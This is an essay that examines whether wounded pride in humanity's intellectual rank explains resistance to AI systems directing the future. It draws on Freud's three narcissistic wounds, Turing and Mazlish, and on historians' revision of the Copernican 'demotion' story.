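# Wounded pride and status-seeking as explanations of why people resist AI authorship of the future

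## What the pride explanation claims

Many people want humans, not AI systems, to decide where civilization goes. They usually cite safety or self-government, but according to the pride explanation, they resist handing the future to machines because humans have long enjoyed being the cleverest beings they know of, and coming second would hurt. Proponents often cite Freud's list of three earlier wounds to human self-love, from Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis.

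Dean Ball is the sort of person the explanation is about. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, and in October 2026 he gave a lecture at Harvard. As The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) recounts, he told his audience that researchers largely expect AI to exceed human intelligence, and so to become better suited than people to run companies and governments. He objected anyway. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said. (He also thought that the industry had overestimated how fast all this would happen, and granted that he could be wrong.)

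"Primacy" can mean being first in ability or being in charge. The pride explanation fits Ball well if he minds humans losing first place, but it may not fit him at all if he minds people no longer running their own institutions. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, is about how people can keep control of their institutions, which suggests that he means being in charge. But a defender of the pride explanation can reply that people rarely say their pride is hurt, and that we would expect them to give a respectable reason whether or not it was.

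Other public figures also mix the two meanings. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Dominion means governing, but it is also a title. In the same article, Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A Labrador is less clever than its owner and does not run the household, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison is meant to hurt because people would be less intelligent or because they would not be in charge.

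### Authorship, rank and pride

Human authorship means people deciding the main course of civilization through their own choices and institutions. (It has nothing to do with copyright or who wrote a text.) *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contains a similar idea under the heading of control at the scale of humanity, meaning a collective capacity to set, and later reset, the goals that determine what future people get. The capacity to reset goals matters because a generation could vote to put an AI permanently in charge of everything, which would leave its grandchildren unable to make a choice that large.

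AI authorship means AI systems, instead of people, deciding the course of the future. The wish for it has recently been named handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines this as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI that would direct the future of the species. The idea comes in degrees. The blogger Scott Alexander has sketched five versions, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places on a slider that starts at "Today: humans", passes "President Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) and ends at "God".

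AI authorship of the future means more than letting a machine do a job. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making on their own. A driverless taxi, for example, decides when to brake but not whether the city should have taxis.

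Rank is humanity's place relative to other agents in intelligence. Status is the esteem that rank brings. Pride is the pleasure people take in whatever reflects well on them or their group, and they are hurt when they lose it. In ordinary life, people often lose one of these without losing the others. For example, an old surgeon whose pupils have overtaken her has lost rank, but she has kept her status if the whole hospital still defers to her, and she may well be proud of the pupils.

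A debunking explanation says where a belief or value came from and is meant to weaken our reasons for holding it. "You only like that restaurant because your brother owns it" is an example. People usually offer the pride explanation to debunk the wish for human authorship of the future, but a psychologist could hold that pride contributes to the wish without objecting to it.

### Three claims in one

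The pride explanation bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

- Pride in rank is among the causes of the objection to AI authorship.
- Without that pride, the objection would disappear.
- The objection is therefore unjustified.

Pride can be one cause of the objection to AI authorship without the whole objection depending on it. Suppose that 70 people in 100 object, and that 60 still object after a researcher stops the loss of rank from hurting them and changes nothing else. Pride was then decisive for ten people, but the objection would not disappear without it. If all 70 still objected, that would not prove that pride had played no part, because someone who objects out of both pride and fear will still object after the pride has gone.

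This form of explanation is older than AI. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attributed aggressive German nationalism to a complex of factors, including wounded collective pride after the Napoleonic wars. His account leaves open whether the nationalism would have arisen without the defeats. Berlin also held that the nationalists had distorted older ideas about the value of diversity and uniqueness. The part hurt pride played in that distortion is not an argument against the original ideas.

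The claim that the objection is unjustified is about reasons, while the other two claims are about causes. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) states the charge bluntly in order to reject it: once AI is better, smarter and more capable than people, standing in its way might seem parochial and selfish. Mills reports a milder version among people at Anthropic, that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. The charge has some force. Humanity may be in the position of a duke who resented the industrial revolution because manufacturers had come to count for more than he did, and few people today have much sympathy for him.

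Anyone who concludes that the objection is unjustified because pride causes it must also assume that nothing else supports it. Skipping this premise commits the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a view is worthless merely from how it arose. The objection could also be shown to be unjustified without any appeal to pride. Someone might show, for example, that human authorship is a bad idea because of the lives lost to slower human decisions.

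### What else could explain the objection

The simplest rival explanation is fear of harm. People may expect an AI in charge to kill them, impoverish them, or let something terrible happen. This fear can also count in favour of AI authorship. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a (hopefully benevolent) AI to end up ruling everybody. He would prefer a different outcome, but he thinks this one is much better than everyone dying, which is what he fears most.

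Doubt that the AI is competent or benign is close to fear, but the doubter questions the premise by asking how anyone knows that an AI would run civilization as well as people would. Teslo mentions in passing that she finds it unclear how people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, explain why this is hard to resolve. Confirming that an AI is reliable and pursues human ends requires a check that does not rest wholly on the AI, so some humans have to understand what they are checking.

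People can dislike being ruled by an AI without doubting its judgment or goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as having no one able to interfere arbitrarily in one's life, whether or not they ever do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this definition to superintelligence, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent governor dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions. It also cites the political philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares rule by AI to slavery, whose defenders often described slaves as happy and content. On this view, keeping people comfortable would not justify an AI's power over them, just as slaves' contentment would not have justified slavery.

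Heidari and Mohseni reach a related conclusion by a different argument. Even if an AI understood human values perfectly, they would still want people to choose what science should pursue, because communities work out what they care about partly by deliberating over it. Similarly, an election would still be necessary even if a machine could predict its result with certainty. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, begins by observing that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and those are technical. Whether an AI would run a civilization "as well as people would" is a technical question only if somebody has already settled what running one well means.

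People may also be attached to their own projects. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes what the philosopher John Danaher calls the severance problem: a common goal in life is to make a difference, and full automation would cut the link between human effort and the world getting better. Barring machines from certain fields helps only in part, because a composer could still know that a machine can do her work as well as she does.

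People's answers to pollsters often fit several of these motives. The firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans about the futures that AI companies themselves describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, attributes the answers to a sense that such futures would erode people's control and the leverage their work now gives them. She may be right, but someone who suspects pride could read the same answers as complaints about humanity's coming loss of status, and a yes or no to a future doesn't show which reading is correct.

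### Four cases

Rank and authorship usually appear in the same story, in which a cleverer machine arrives and takes over. Separating them gives four cases.

Humans keep both if nobody builds superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, favours not building it, because he thinks every other alternative to a handover is at least as doomed as a handover itself.

Humans can keep first rank and lose authorship anyway. *human empowerment in an ai society* gives the example of nations stuck in an endless arms race that none of them wanted: every participant is human, and no one is steering. (No AI is steering either, so this is a loss of human authorship without any AI authorship. A version with AI in it would be a society that hands over one decision after another to automated systems, each no cleverer than the clerk it replaced, until nobody can change course.)

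Heidari and Mohseni imagine a world in which humans no longer rank first but keep authorship. In it, AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists at the core tasks of research, while people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for them.

Humans lose both in Alexander's "God" version. In the passage Teslo quotes, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, meaning that it shares their aims, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

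The explanations lead to different expectations about who should object to what:

| Case | Pride in rank | Fear of harm | Dislike of being ruled | Attachment to one's own projects | Doubt about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rank, keep authorship: no superintelligence | No objection | No objection to AI | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Keep rank, lose authorship: the unwanted arms race | No objection | Strong objection | Weak, since nobody rules; strong if a ruler appears | Objection, since effort no longer alters the course | None, unless AI runs part of it |
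| Lose rank, keep authorship: AI does the science, people direct it | Objection | Only as far as the AI is dangerous | No objection while people can overrule it | Some, since a scientist's own work counts for less | Some, less where people can check |
| Lose rank, lose authorship: the "God" version | Objection | Objection until convinced of safety | Objection, however kind the AI | Objection | Objection until someone can verify |

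The bottom row of the table describes a future in which AI is both cleverer than people and in charge of them, and every explanation predicts that people will object to it. The public argument is almost entirely about this case, so when Ball or Teslo objects to such a future, the objection doesn't show whether pride or one of the rival explanations is correct. The two mixed cases are more informative. If pride in rank fully explains the resistance, people should mind a superior AI that takes orders from them, and should be fairly calm about losing the future to something stupider than they are.

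Even the mixed cases need care. Mowshowitz does not expect people to stay in control of superintelligence for long by any method that anyone has proposed, and somebody who agrees with him could dread losing rank without being vain, because authorship would be lost with it. A fair test therefore has to make human control believable as well as stipulate it. Attachment to one's own projects also complicates the case, since a scientist may be sad about a better machine simply because her work has stopped mattering. A cleaner example would be an AI that outthinks everyone on television each evening but holds no office and does nobody's job. Pride is the only motive that would give people much reason to object to it. *varieties of doom* includes a guess about a similar case, in which CelestAI, a fictional AI, looks after humanity in a simulated world. The essay predicts that people would deeply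 resent having to watch her being better than them all day, and observes that most people put up with geniuses because the geniuses are somewhere else. If so, an AI's visibility should matter a good deal to people's pride, but hardly at all to the question of who governs.

A believer in the pride explanation can also stretch it to cover lost authorship as well as lost rank, by arguing that taking orders is humiliating. This may be true of some people, but it replaces the "no objection" entry in the pride column with an objection, and the explanation then becomes very hard to tell apart from a dislike of being ruled. One way to separate them again is to replace the AI with a wise and kindly human autocrat, so that humans keep their rank as a species. People whose objection was to losing first place among thinking beings should then stop objecting, while people who object to having a master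 should still object.

Resistance that comes from fear or doubt should fade as proof of safety accumulates, while resistance that comes from pride, dislike of being ruled or attachment to one's projects should stay about the same. Heidari and Mohseni say that if someone verifiably solved alignment, their practical argument for human checks would weaken, but their arguments from the worth of understanding and from self-determination would not. Mills quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that people will often "want to stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better. Fear of bad decisions and doubt about the AI's competence don't explain that preference, but pride or the wish for self-government could.

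### Which evidence bears on which claim

Experiments are the most direct way to test whether pride is one of the causes. A researcher can make people feel that machines are overtaking them, without changing anything about who decides, and see whether their resistance to AI rises. History provides less direct evidence. If earlier demotions of humanity never hurt very much, there is less reason to expect this one to. Surveys that ask people for their reasons are useful, but they are weak evidence because people may hide that pride motivates them, or not notice it.

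The claim that the objection would disappear without pride is harder to establish, because it concerns what would remain if pride were removed. An experiment in which wounded pride makes people somewhat more hostile to AI does not test this. The relevant evidence comes from people who have lost rank and got used to it, as in chess, where machines have long been the stronger players. If such people still want humans to run the game, something other than fresh hurt must explain the wish, although running a chess federation is a much smaller matter than running a civilization. It also helps to ask people who never took much pride in the species what they want. How much of the objection depends on pride may vary from person to person, from all of it to none.

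Experiments alone cannot show that the objection is unjustified. That requires philosophical argument about whether pride in being human is ever appropriate and whether a value that began in pride can later be justified on other grounds. Psychological findings can serve as premises in that argument. If people lost all interest in self-government once their pride was soothed, Pettit's account of freedom would not describe what motivates them, and a defender of human authorship would have to argue that freedom as Pettit describes it should motivate them.

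## Freud's three wounds and the proposals to add AI

Freud listed the three wounds in 1917, in a short paper about why people disliked psychoanalysis. Santaella and Kaufman (2024) recount in *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano* that a Hungarian editor had asked him for an article, and he wrote it for educated readers outside his field. In the English translation, *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920), Freud starts by claiming that the difficulty is emotional, because psychoanalysis puts people off and people don't easily understand what they have no sympathy for.

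### Self-love and the three blows

Freud first explains what he means by self-love. He calls the sexual drive as it appears in the mind libido, and includes in it a person's whole capacity for love. Infants direct all of it at themselves, a state he calls narcissism. As they grow up, they direct more of it at other people and things, but some always stays with the self, and the rest can return. Freud compares this to an amoeba, which pushes out parts of its body and can pull them back in. Adults therefore never wholly give up self-love, so it can still be hurt.

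Freud's evidence for all this came from treating patients. He then moves on to "mankind's self-love" with little argument, remarking only that early humans were so narcissistic that they believed their thoughts could change the world by magic. Humanity has no mind with which to love itself, so his claim makes most sense as one about individuals, who each take some pride in being human.

The cosmological blow destroyed the belief that the earth stands still at the centre of the universe. People had trusted their senses and taken the earth's position as a sign of its dominance, which suited their wish to feel like lords of the world. Freud connects the end of this illusion with Copernicus, although he concedes that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed that the earth orbits the sun in the third century BC. According to Freud, the blow fell only when the theory was generally accepted.

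The biological blow was to the belief that humans are a different kind of being from animals. Freud thinks that people came to dominate the other animals, then denied them reason and claimed immortal souls and divine ancestry for themselves. He considers this conceit a late development, because children see no such divide, and neither do peoples who trace their descent from an animal. Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, but people continued to dominate them, including on farms and in zoos.

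The psychological blow, which Freud calls the most painful, destroyed the belief that people are in charge of their own minds. The ego, roughly the conscious self, assumes that it is aware of everything important in the mind and controls the rest. Freud compares it to an absolute ruler who listens to his highest officials and never goes among the people. His neurotic patients had thoughts and impulses they could neither explain nor dismiss, and he concluded that the ego is "not master in its own house".

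Freud's list combines several kinds of loss that need to be kept separate in the argument about AI. Darwin took away a human claim to be special but left human power intact, whereas Freud's own discovery, if he was right, concerned whether the conscious mind controls what people do.

### A theory about critics

"No wonder," Freud writes, that the ego "obstinately refuses to believe" in psychoanalysis. This is what the list was for. He needed to explain why so many people rejected his theory, and the explanation was that it hurt them. But someone could also have rejected psychoanalysis because a few doctors' reports about their patients seemed like poor evidence for a theory of everybody's mind, and nothing in the paper would help a reader tell this critic from a wounded one. (Freud does answer one criticism on its merits. To people who complained that he was one-sided about sex, he replied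 that a chemist who studies chemical attraction isn't denying gravity.)

Freud also noted that the philosopher Schopenhauer had already written about an unconscious will and the importance of sex without provoking the same hostility. He argued that philosophers only assert such ideas in the abstract, while psychoanalysis proves them with material that touches each person individually. If he was right, people can hear that their species is less impressive than they thought without being upset, as long as the claim stays general. A translator might read for years that machines will outthink humanity and mind only when one translates better than she does. By then she is also worried about her work and income, so it's hard to say how much of her distress is on behalf of the species.

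Karl Abraham, a psychoanalyst then working in a military hospital in Allenstein, East Prussia, noticed where Freud had put himself on the list. He read the proofs in March 1917. In their letters, published as Freud and Abraham (2009), *Briefwechsel 1907-1925*, he told Freud that he had enjoyed the paper most of all as a personal document, and tried to tempt him to visit by mentioning that "your colleague Copernicus" had lived in Allenstein for years. Freud replied a week later that Abraham was right, and that the list must look like a claim to a place beside Copernicus and Darwin. He said he hadn't wanted to give up an interesting idea for that reason, so he had at least pushed Schopenhauer to the front.

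The reply is good-humoured, but it also shows that the diagnosis can be applied to Freud himself. He had his own pride at stake in promoting psychoanalysis, just as his critics may have had theirs at stake in rejecting it, and we can't judge from anyone's pride whether he was right about the unconscious.

The pairing of Copernicus with Darwin also predates Freud. In Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, the historian Gabriel Finkelstein traces it to Emil du Bois-Reymond, a German physiologist whose popular essays Freud had read. In a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882, du Bois-Reymond called him the Copernicus of the organic world. In his account, Copernicus reduced the earth to an insignificant planet, but Darwin's effect on humanity was closer to a promotion. People had stood apart from the other animals as beyond comparison, and now they took their "proper place at the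 head of" their brethren. Du Bois-Reymond thus told much the same history as Freud without treating Darwin's part in it as a wound. Whether people at the time felt wounded is a question for historians.

### What people would lose to machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing made a similar diagnosis of people who denied that machines could think, though he didn't mention Freud. One of the objections he considered, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. Turing suspected that this affected most people who considered the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that it is necessarily so, because then it is in no danger of losing its "commanding position".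 He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

Turing went further in a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Even if people could keep cleverer machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He thus expected losing first rank to hurt even if humans kept authorship. He added that being overtaken by the pig or the rat would be a similar humiliation, so on this view it hardly matters who overtakes us. Nobody worries about pigs and rats, he said, only because they have shown so little sign of getting cleverer.

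In a 1967 essay and a 1993 book, both called *The Fourth Discontinuity*, the historian Bruce Mazlish built on the psychologist Jerome Bruner's rereading of Freud. As Santaella and Kaufman explain, Bruner had redescribed Freud's three blows as the removal of false gaps between the earth and the cosmos, between humans and animals, and between people and the unknown parts of their own minds. Mazlish added the gap between humans and machines. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, he held that people differ from machines only in degree and predicted that they would soon stop thinking of themselves as separate from them.

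Pylyshyn and Bannon placed Mazlish's essay first among the readings on machine intelligence in their anthology about computers, so the idea had some standing in the field. The Kirkus reviewer found *The Fourth Discontinuity* interesting but finally unconvincing. Mazlish's claim is that people are continuous with machines, which doesn't imply that machines are better than people. It could wound human pride even if every machine were much less intelligent than every person, just as Darwin's theory did although apes are less intelligent than people.

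Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also placed computers after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. In his view, thinking machines end humanity's claim to be the only species that can manipulate its surroundings in complex, intelligent ways.

For Santaella and Kaufman, who write about AI systems that produce text and images, the lost possession is language. They say image generators caused less of an uproar than ChatGPT because only a few professions make pictures, while everyone talks. This fits Freud's remark that a doctrine hurts when it touches each person individually. But they also mention artists whose work companies had copied without permission, a fake photograph of Donald Trump under arrest, and writers who feared for their jobs. People had reason to object to any of these whether or not they felt less special.

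In 2025, Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr described a possible "metaphysical humiliation", in which AI would threaten humanity's exclusive claim to reason, freedom and moral standing at once. Their argument about freedom relies on the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that conscious beings are condemned to be free because they have to make themselves into something. A conscious AI would be in the same position, and it might also have rights. If a machine could suffer as a dog does, humans would have to share their moral standing with it, even if they remained far more intelligent.

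The "fourth wound" covers several hypotheses, and one can be true without the others, so anyone looking for it has to specify what people's pride rested on. If they valued being the only ones with language, the hurt should have been worst soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and should gradually be fading. If they valued being the cleverest, it should grow as machines pull further ahead.

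### What hurt people are supposed to do

The most common prediction is that people whose pride is hurt will deny that machines can really think. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection is an example. Santaella and Kaufman find the same defence in the unqualified claim that AI is not intelligent, which people usually make without defining intelligence.

But such statements may also be true, or at least sincere. Santaella and Kaufman themselves write that ChatGPT regurgitates combinations of texts that humans wrote, and that its applications only simulate human abilities. An unfriendly reader could say that they were protecting their own pride. It is more natural to read them as describing a chatbot as they saw it in 2024, but then the people they diagnose deserve the same charitable reading.

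The diagnosis fits some older disputes badly. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, argued that controversies about AI are really about human nature. She described philosophers alarmed by the thought that if a machine can think, a thinking person is just a machine. One of them, J. R. Lucas, argued in 1961 that for any given machine, a person can see the truth of some statement that the machine can't prove. Some critics accused him of having too exalted a view of people. Turing had already admitted that catching a machine out in this way makes us feel superior, and had called it a petty triumph over one machine when there might always be a cleverer one.

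But John Searle, whom she also discusses, is a much worse fit. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to match Chinese symbols, so well that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. As Grabiner points out, he did not object to the idea that a collection of metal and circuits could think, a possibility that someone defending a human monopoly on thought would hardly have left open.

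In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple tricks, such as asking to hear more about the family whenever someone mentioned their mother. He was shocked that people believed the program could think. He came to argue that regarding people as programmed machines was morally wrong as well as false, because it would affect how we treat them. He was concerned for people who might suffer from being thought of in this way, and he could have had that concern without caring whether humans ranked first.

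Even where pride leads people to deny that machines can think, that denial is different from wanting human authorship. Somebody who is sure that machines can't think may see no danger of their taking over, and so have no strong opinion about it. Dean Ball, by contrast, objected to a handover without doubting what machines will be able to do. Denial could still lead a person to favor human authorship, if they argue that AI shouldn't be allowed to decide anything because it doesn't really understand anything. But that view should weaken as the machines improve, unless the person keeps finding new reasons to say that the machines don't understand.

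Hurt pride might also push people in the opposite direction. In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at having been born, with all their defects, when the machines around them were designed. People who feel this want to become more like their machines, and some of them might also want the machines to take charge.

Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, comes closest to explaining the wish for human control. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), he called AI a "Copernican Trauma in the making" because it reveals that intelligence is not unique to humans. He sorted Western responses to AI into the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Bargaining, the relevant stage here, covers the belief that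 people can and should control AI through legislation, citizens' assemblies and "alignment" with human values.

Bratton's case against bargaining does not depend on grief, however. He argues that governments could write treaties about nuclear weapons because they understood what the weapons did, whereas nobody yet understands what AI is. He also doubts that human values are clear or universal enough to build into a machine. A legislator, grieving or not, could try to answer these arguments.

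He calls the labels "mere typology" and denies that they are a psychological diagnosis, and he thinks every stage contains some wisdom along with the self-deception. Some of the deniers he describes are motivated by anti-capitalist politics, and others had staked their reputations on the failure of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Neither motive has much to do with pride in the species. His list also includes acceptance, which he describes as "in a rush to abdicate", so a person who wants to hand everything over to AI is as likely to be grieving as one who refuses.

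Pride can explain why people want human authorship only if being in charge eases the hurt. Fleischhacker and colleagues seem to think it would. They call the fourth humiliation a hypothetical question and conclude that people could soften or even prevent it through regulation and human-centred development. Turing expected people to feel humbled even if they could still turn the machine off. If he was right, wounded pride gives people a reason to wish that nobody would build the machine, but much less reason to care who runs things once somebody has. None of these writers measured whether being in charge affects the hurt.

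## What historians found about the Copernican, Darwinian and Freudian wounds

Freud offered his list as history, so historians can check it. His account of the Copernican wound is true only if Europeans were proud of living at the centre of the universe and minded losing that place. Historians have doubted both since the 1930s. They have also studied how Darwin's and Freud's first readers reacted, and the three cases differ considerably.

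### The bottom of the universe

Before Copernicus published his theory in 1543, most educated Europeans accepted Aristotle and the astronomer Ptolemy's picture of the universe. The Earth sat motionless in the middle, and nested spheres carried the moon, sun, planets and stars around it. Everything below the moon changed and decayed, while the heavens were made of a finer substance that never did. Singham (2007) explains in *The Copernican myths* that Aristotle put the Earth in the middle for a physical reason. He thought that heavy matter sinks towards the centre of the universe, and the Earth is heavy.

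This made the centre the bottom of the world, which the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy described in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) as the point farthest from God's heaven, where the dregs of creation collected. Because hell lay at the very middle, he called the medieval world "diabolocentric", at least in its geometry. The twelfth-century poet Alain de Lille compared man to a foreigner living in the suburbs of the world, according to *Géocentrisme, héliocentrisme, anthropocentrisme* (Stoffel, 2001). Rémi Brague, a historian of philosophy, summed up the argument in the title of a 1997 article, *Geocentrism as a Humiliation for Man*.

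People also did not think the Earth was large. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides calculated in the twelfth century that somebody walking forty leagues a day would need about 8,700 years to get from the centre of the Earth to the top of Saturn's sphere. He asked how anyone could believe that things on this scale existed for his sake.

Rude remarks about the Earth were common in the period, so people could repeat them without feeling humble. But some of Copernicus's opponents used the Earth's low status as a premise. John Wilkins, an English clergyman who defended the new astronomy, listed their arguments in 1640. Lovejoy quotes one of them, that the Earth consists of baser matter than anything else and so must be in the centre, "which is the worst place". These opponents thought Copernicus had put the Earth too high. Galileo agreed that the Earth's status was at stake, but he argued for raising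 it. In 1610 he promised to prove that the Earth was a planet brighter than the moon, and not the sump where the filth of the universe collects.

The literary scholar Dennis Danielson has done the most to spread this revision. *The Great Copernican Cliché* (Danielson, 2001) describes the Copernicans' enthusiasm about humanity's "exaltation to the dance of the stars". He still argues this in *Busting Myths in A Universe of Earths*, where he writes that Copernicus raised the Earth to the rank of Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which people could see shining in the sky and had named after gods.

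### Two maps of value

If the centre of the universe was considered such a bad place, it is strange that later generations remembered it as a place of honour. Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, explains this by distinguishing an astronomical system, which describes where things are, from a map of value, which describes which places are good.

In the picture of the universe that went with the old astronomy, the sphere of the stars was at the top, with God beyond it, and the Earth was at the bottom. Motion and power came down from above. The Earth could be at both the centre and the bottom because, if the whole surface of a sphere is "up", the lowest point is the centre, which is farthest from the surface.

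The new astronomy came with a spherical picture of the cosmos in which power came from the centre and weakened with distance. This made the centre, where the sun was, the best place. Copernicans had to argue for this because many of their readers considered the centre the lowest place in the cosmos, and they had just put the noblest object in the sky there. According to a 2009 chapter by Danielson, quoted in *Dennis R. Danielson on Heliocentrism as a Promotion*, Copernicus and his followers did what they could to raise the centre's status. Kepler went furthest. According to Lovejoy, Kepler made the sun a symbol of God the Father, and therefore the only body fit for the centre.

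Copernicus promoted the Earth and demoted the sun on the vertical map, but he demoted the Earth on the spherical map. In Stoffel's reconstruction, the demotion story began when writers who had grown up with the spherical map assumed that everyone had always used it. These writers considered the centre a place of honour, so they concluded that their ancestors had been vain to put the Earth there.

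Stoffel presents the two maps as his own model, to be judged by how well it fits the texts. It fits Wilkins's opponents well. It also allows for some real disappointment, because people held different maps at the same time. Around 1620, one reader of Copernicus may have been sorry that the Earth had lost the best place in the universe, while his neighbour thought it had left the worst place and wondered why it deserved to. Stoffel complains that earlier critics of the demotion story overlooked this difference.

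### What did flatter people

The old cosmology flattered humans in other ways. Stoffel thinks that historians on both sides have paid too much attention to the Earth's position and too little to its stillness. In that cosmology, the heavenly bodies circled the Earth and supplied it with light, warmth and seasons while it did nothing, which suggested that they existed to serve it. In Stoffel's view, people who argued about humanity's worth, for or against Copernicus, cared chiefly about this stillness. If so, Copernicus did take something away from them by arguing that the Earth moves.

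The sharpest critic of the revision is the philosopher Ünsal Çimen. Brague and Danielson had acknowledged one medieval writer who inferred human importance from the Earth's position, the tenth-century Jewish theologian Saadia Gaon. Saadia argued that precious things in nature are found in the middle, like the yolk in an egg and the heart in the chest. He reasoned that the purpose of creation must therefore be on the Earth, which is in the middle of the heavens, and that it must be humans, because soil and water are lifeless and animals lack reason. Brague dismissed this view as one that nobody else shared. Çimen (2023), in *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism*, replies that other eminent thinkers shared it.

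Çimen cites Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, whom Danielson likes to quote for calling the lower world filthy. In the same work, from the 1480s, Pico has God tell man that he has been set at the centre so that he can see everything more easily. Çimen also cites the influential medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who called the Earth the most ignoble of bodies. Aquinas also thought it reasonable to say that God made the heavenly bodies for man's sake, because the human soul surpasses them by more than they surpass the human body.

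Çimen shows that believing they lived at the bottom of the universe did not keep people humble. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne complained that a creature lodged in the mire of the world was setting itself above the moon in its imagination. But among Saadia, Pico and Aquinas, only Saadia argues that humans are important because they are at the center. Pico values the center for its view of the world, and Aquinas relies on the soul, which Copernicus's theory did not affect. Copernicus himself believed that the world had been created for man, as Stoffel points out, and evidently saw no conflict between that belief and a moving Earth.

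Lovejoy conceded that medieval Christians had grounds for a high opinion of themselves. They believed the Earth was the only place where the fate of souls was still undecided, so armies of angels and devils fought over it. He argued that the real threat to this view was the idea that other planets had inhabitants too. The political writer Thomas Paine later asked whether every world had had its own Eve, apple, serpent and redeemer. Copernicus's theory made inhabited worlds easier to imagine because it turned the Earth into one planet among several. But it did not imply that they existed, and some people had believed in them before him. Lovejoy adds that early seventeenth-century theologians knew about the difficulty and don't seem to have found it very serious.

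Still, Stoffel lists several substitutes that some people found for the central position, as one would expect if they cared where they were. The Earth had three bodies on either side of it, counting the sun, and at first it was the only planet known to have a moon. Long afterwards, some claimed that the solar system was at the centre of the galaxy and, when that proved wrong, that the galaxy was at the centre of the universe.

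### Why people resisted Copernicus

Astronomers had better reasons to resist Copernicus than the wounded pride Freud proposed, and *The Case Against Copernicus* (Danielson and Graney, 2014) sets them out. By 1600 no more than a dozen serious astronomers believed that the Earth moved. The most troublesome objection came from Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age. If the Earth travels around the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, as nearby trees shift against a distant hill when one walks past them. Nobody could detect any shift, so if the Earth moved, the stars had to be so far away that the shift was too small to see. But stars seemed to have a measurable width, and the farther away an object of a given apparent width is, the bigger it has to be. Brahe calculated that a typical star would have to be about as wide as the Earth's entire orbit, which he thought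 absurd.

Brahe's reasoning was sound. The apparent widths of the stars were an illusion caused by how light passes through a small opening, which nobody could explain until the nineteenth century. Nobody convincingly measured a star's yearly shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. In the meantime, Copernicans had to say that an infinite God could make stars as large as he liked. Brahe may have been proud, but he would have had the same reasons without pride.

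Clergymen mostly objected that Copernicus's theory contradicted the Bible. Luther complained in 1539 that Joshua had commanded the sun to stand still, not the Earth. Protestants started this opposition, and the Catholic Church joined in 1616.

Leonid Azaroff replied to Singham in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* (2008), defending the familiar story and objecting that Singham had left out facts that support it, such as the Pope's demand that Galileo recant. But Azaroff doesn't discuss whether people thought the centre was a good place. He attributes opposition to heliocentrism mainly to attachment to Aristotle and the status quo, which is different from vanity about the species. Another critic, Robert Oerter, addressed whether physicists really teach the version that Singham attacked. Neither reply provides evidence for Freud's claim that heliocentrism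 wounded human pride.

The demotion story seems to date from about 1650. Singham guesses that religious opponents of Copernicus may have promoted it to turn ordinary believers against him by appealing to their pride, which could have worked only if the believers had such pride. But the best-known early examples come from Copernicus's supporters. Around 1650, Cyrano de Bergerac mocked the "intolerable pride" of people who supposed that nature existed for them, as though the sun had been lit to ripen their fruit and fatten their cabbages. In a dialogue of 1686 by Bernard de Fontenelle, a philosopher says that he is very pleased with Copernicus for having humbled human vanity. Both writers attributed this pride to other people and enjoyed doing so. Stoffel found in 2001 that this was typical of the Copernicans, who were glad about the sun's new position and pleased with themselves for having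 outgrown a childish conceit.

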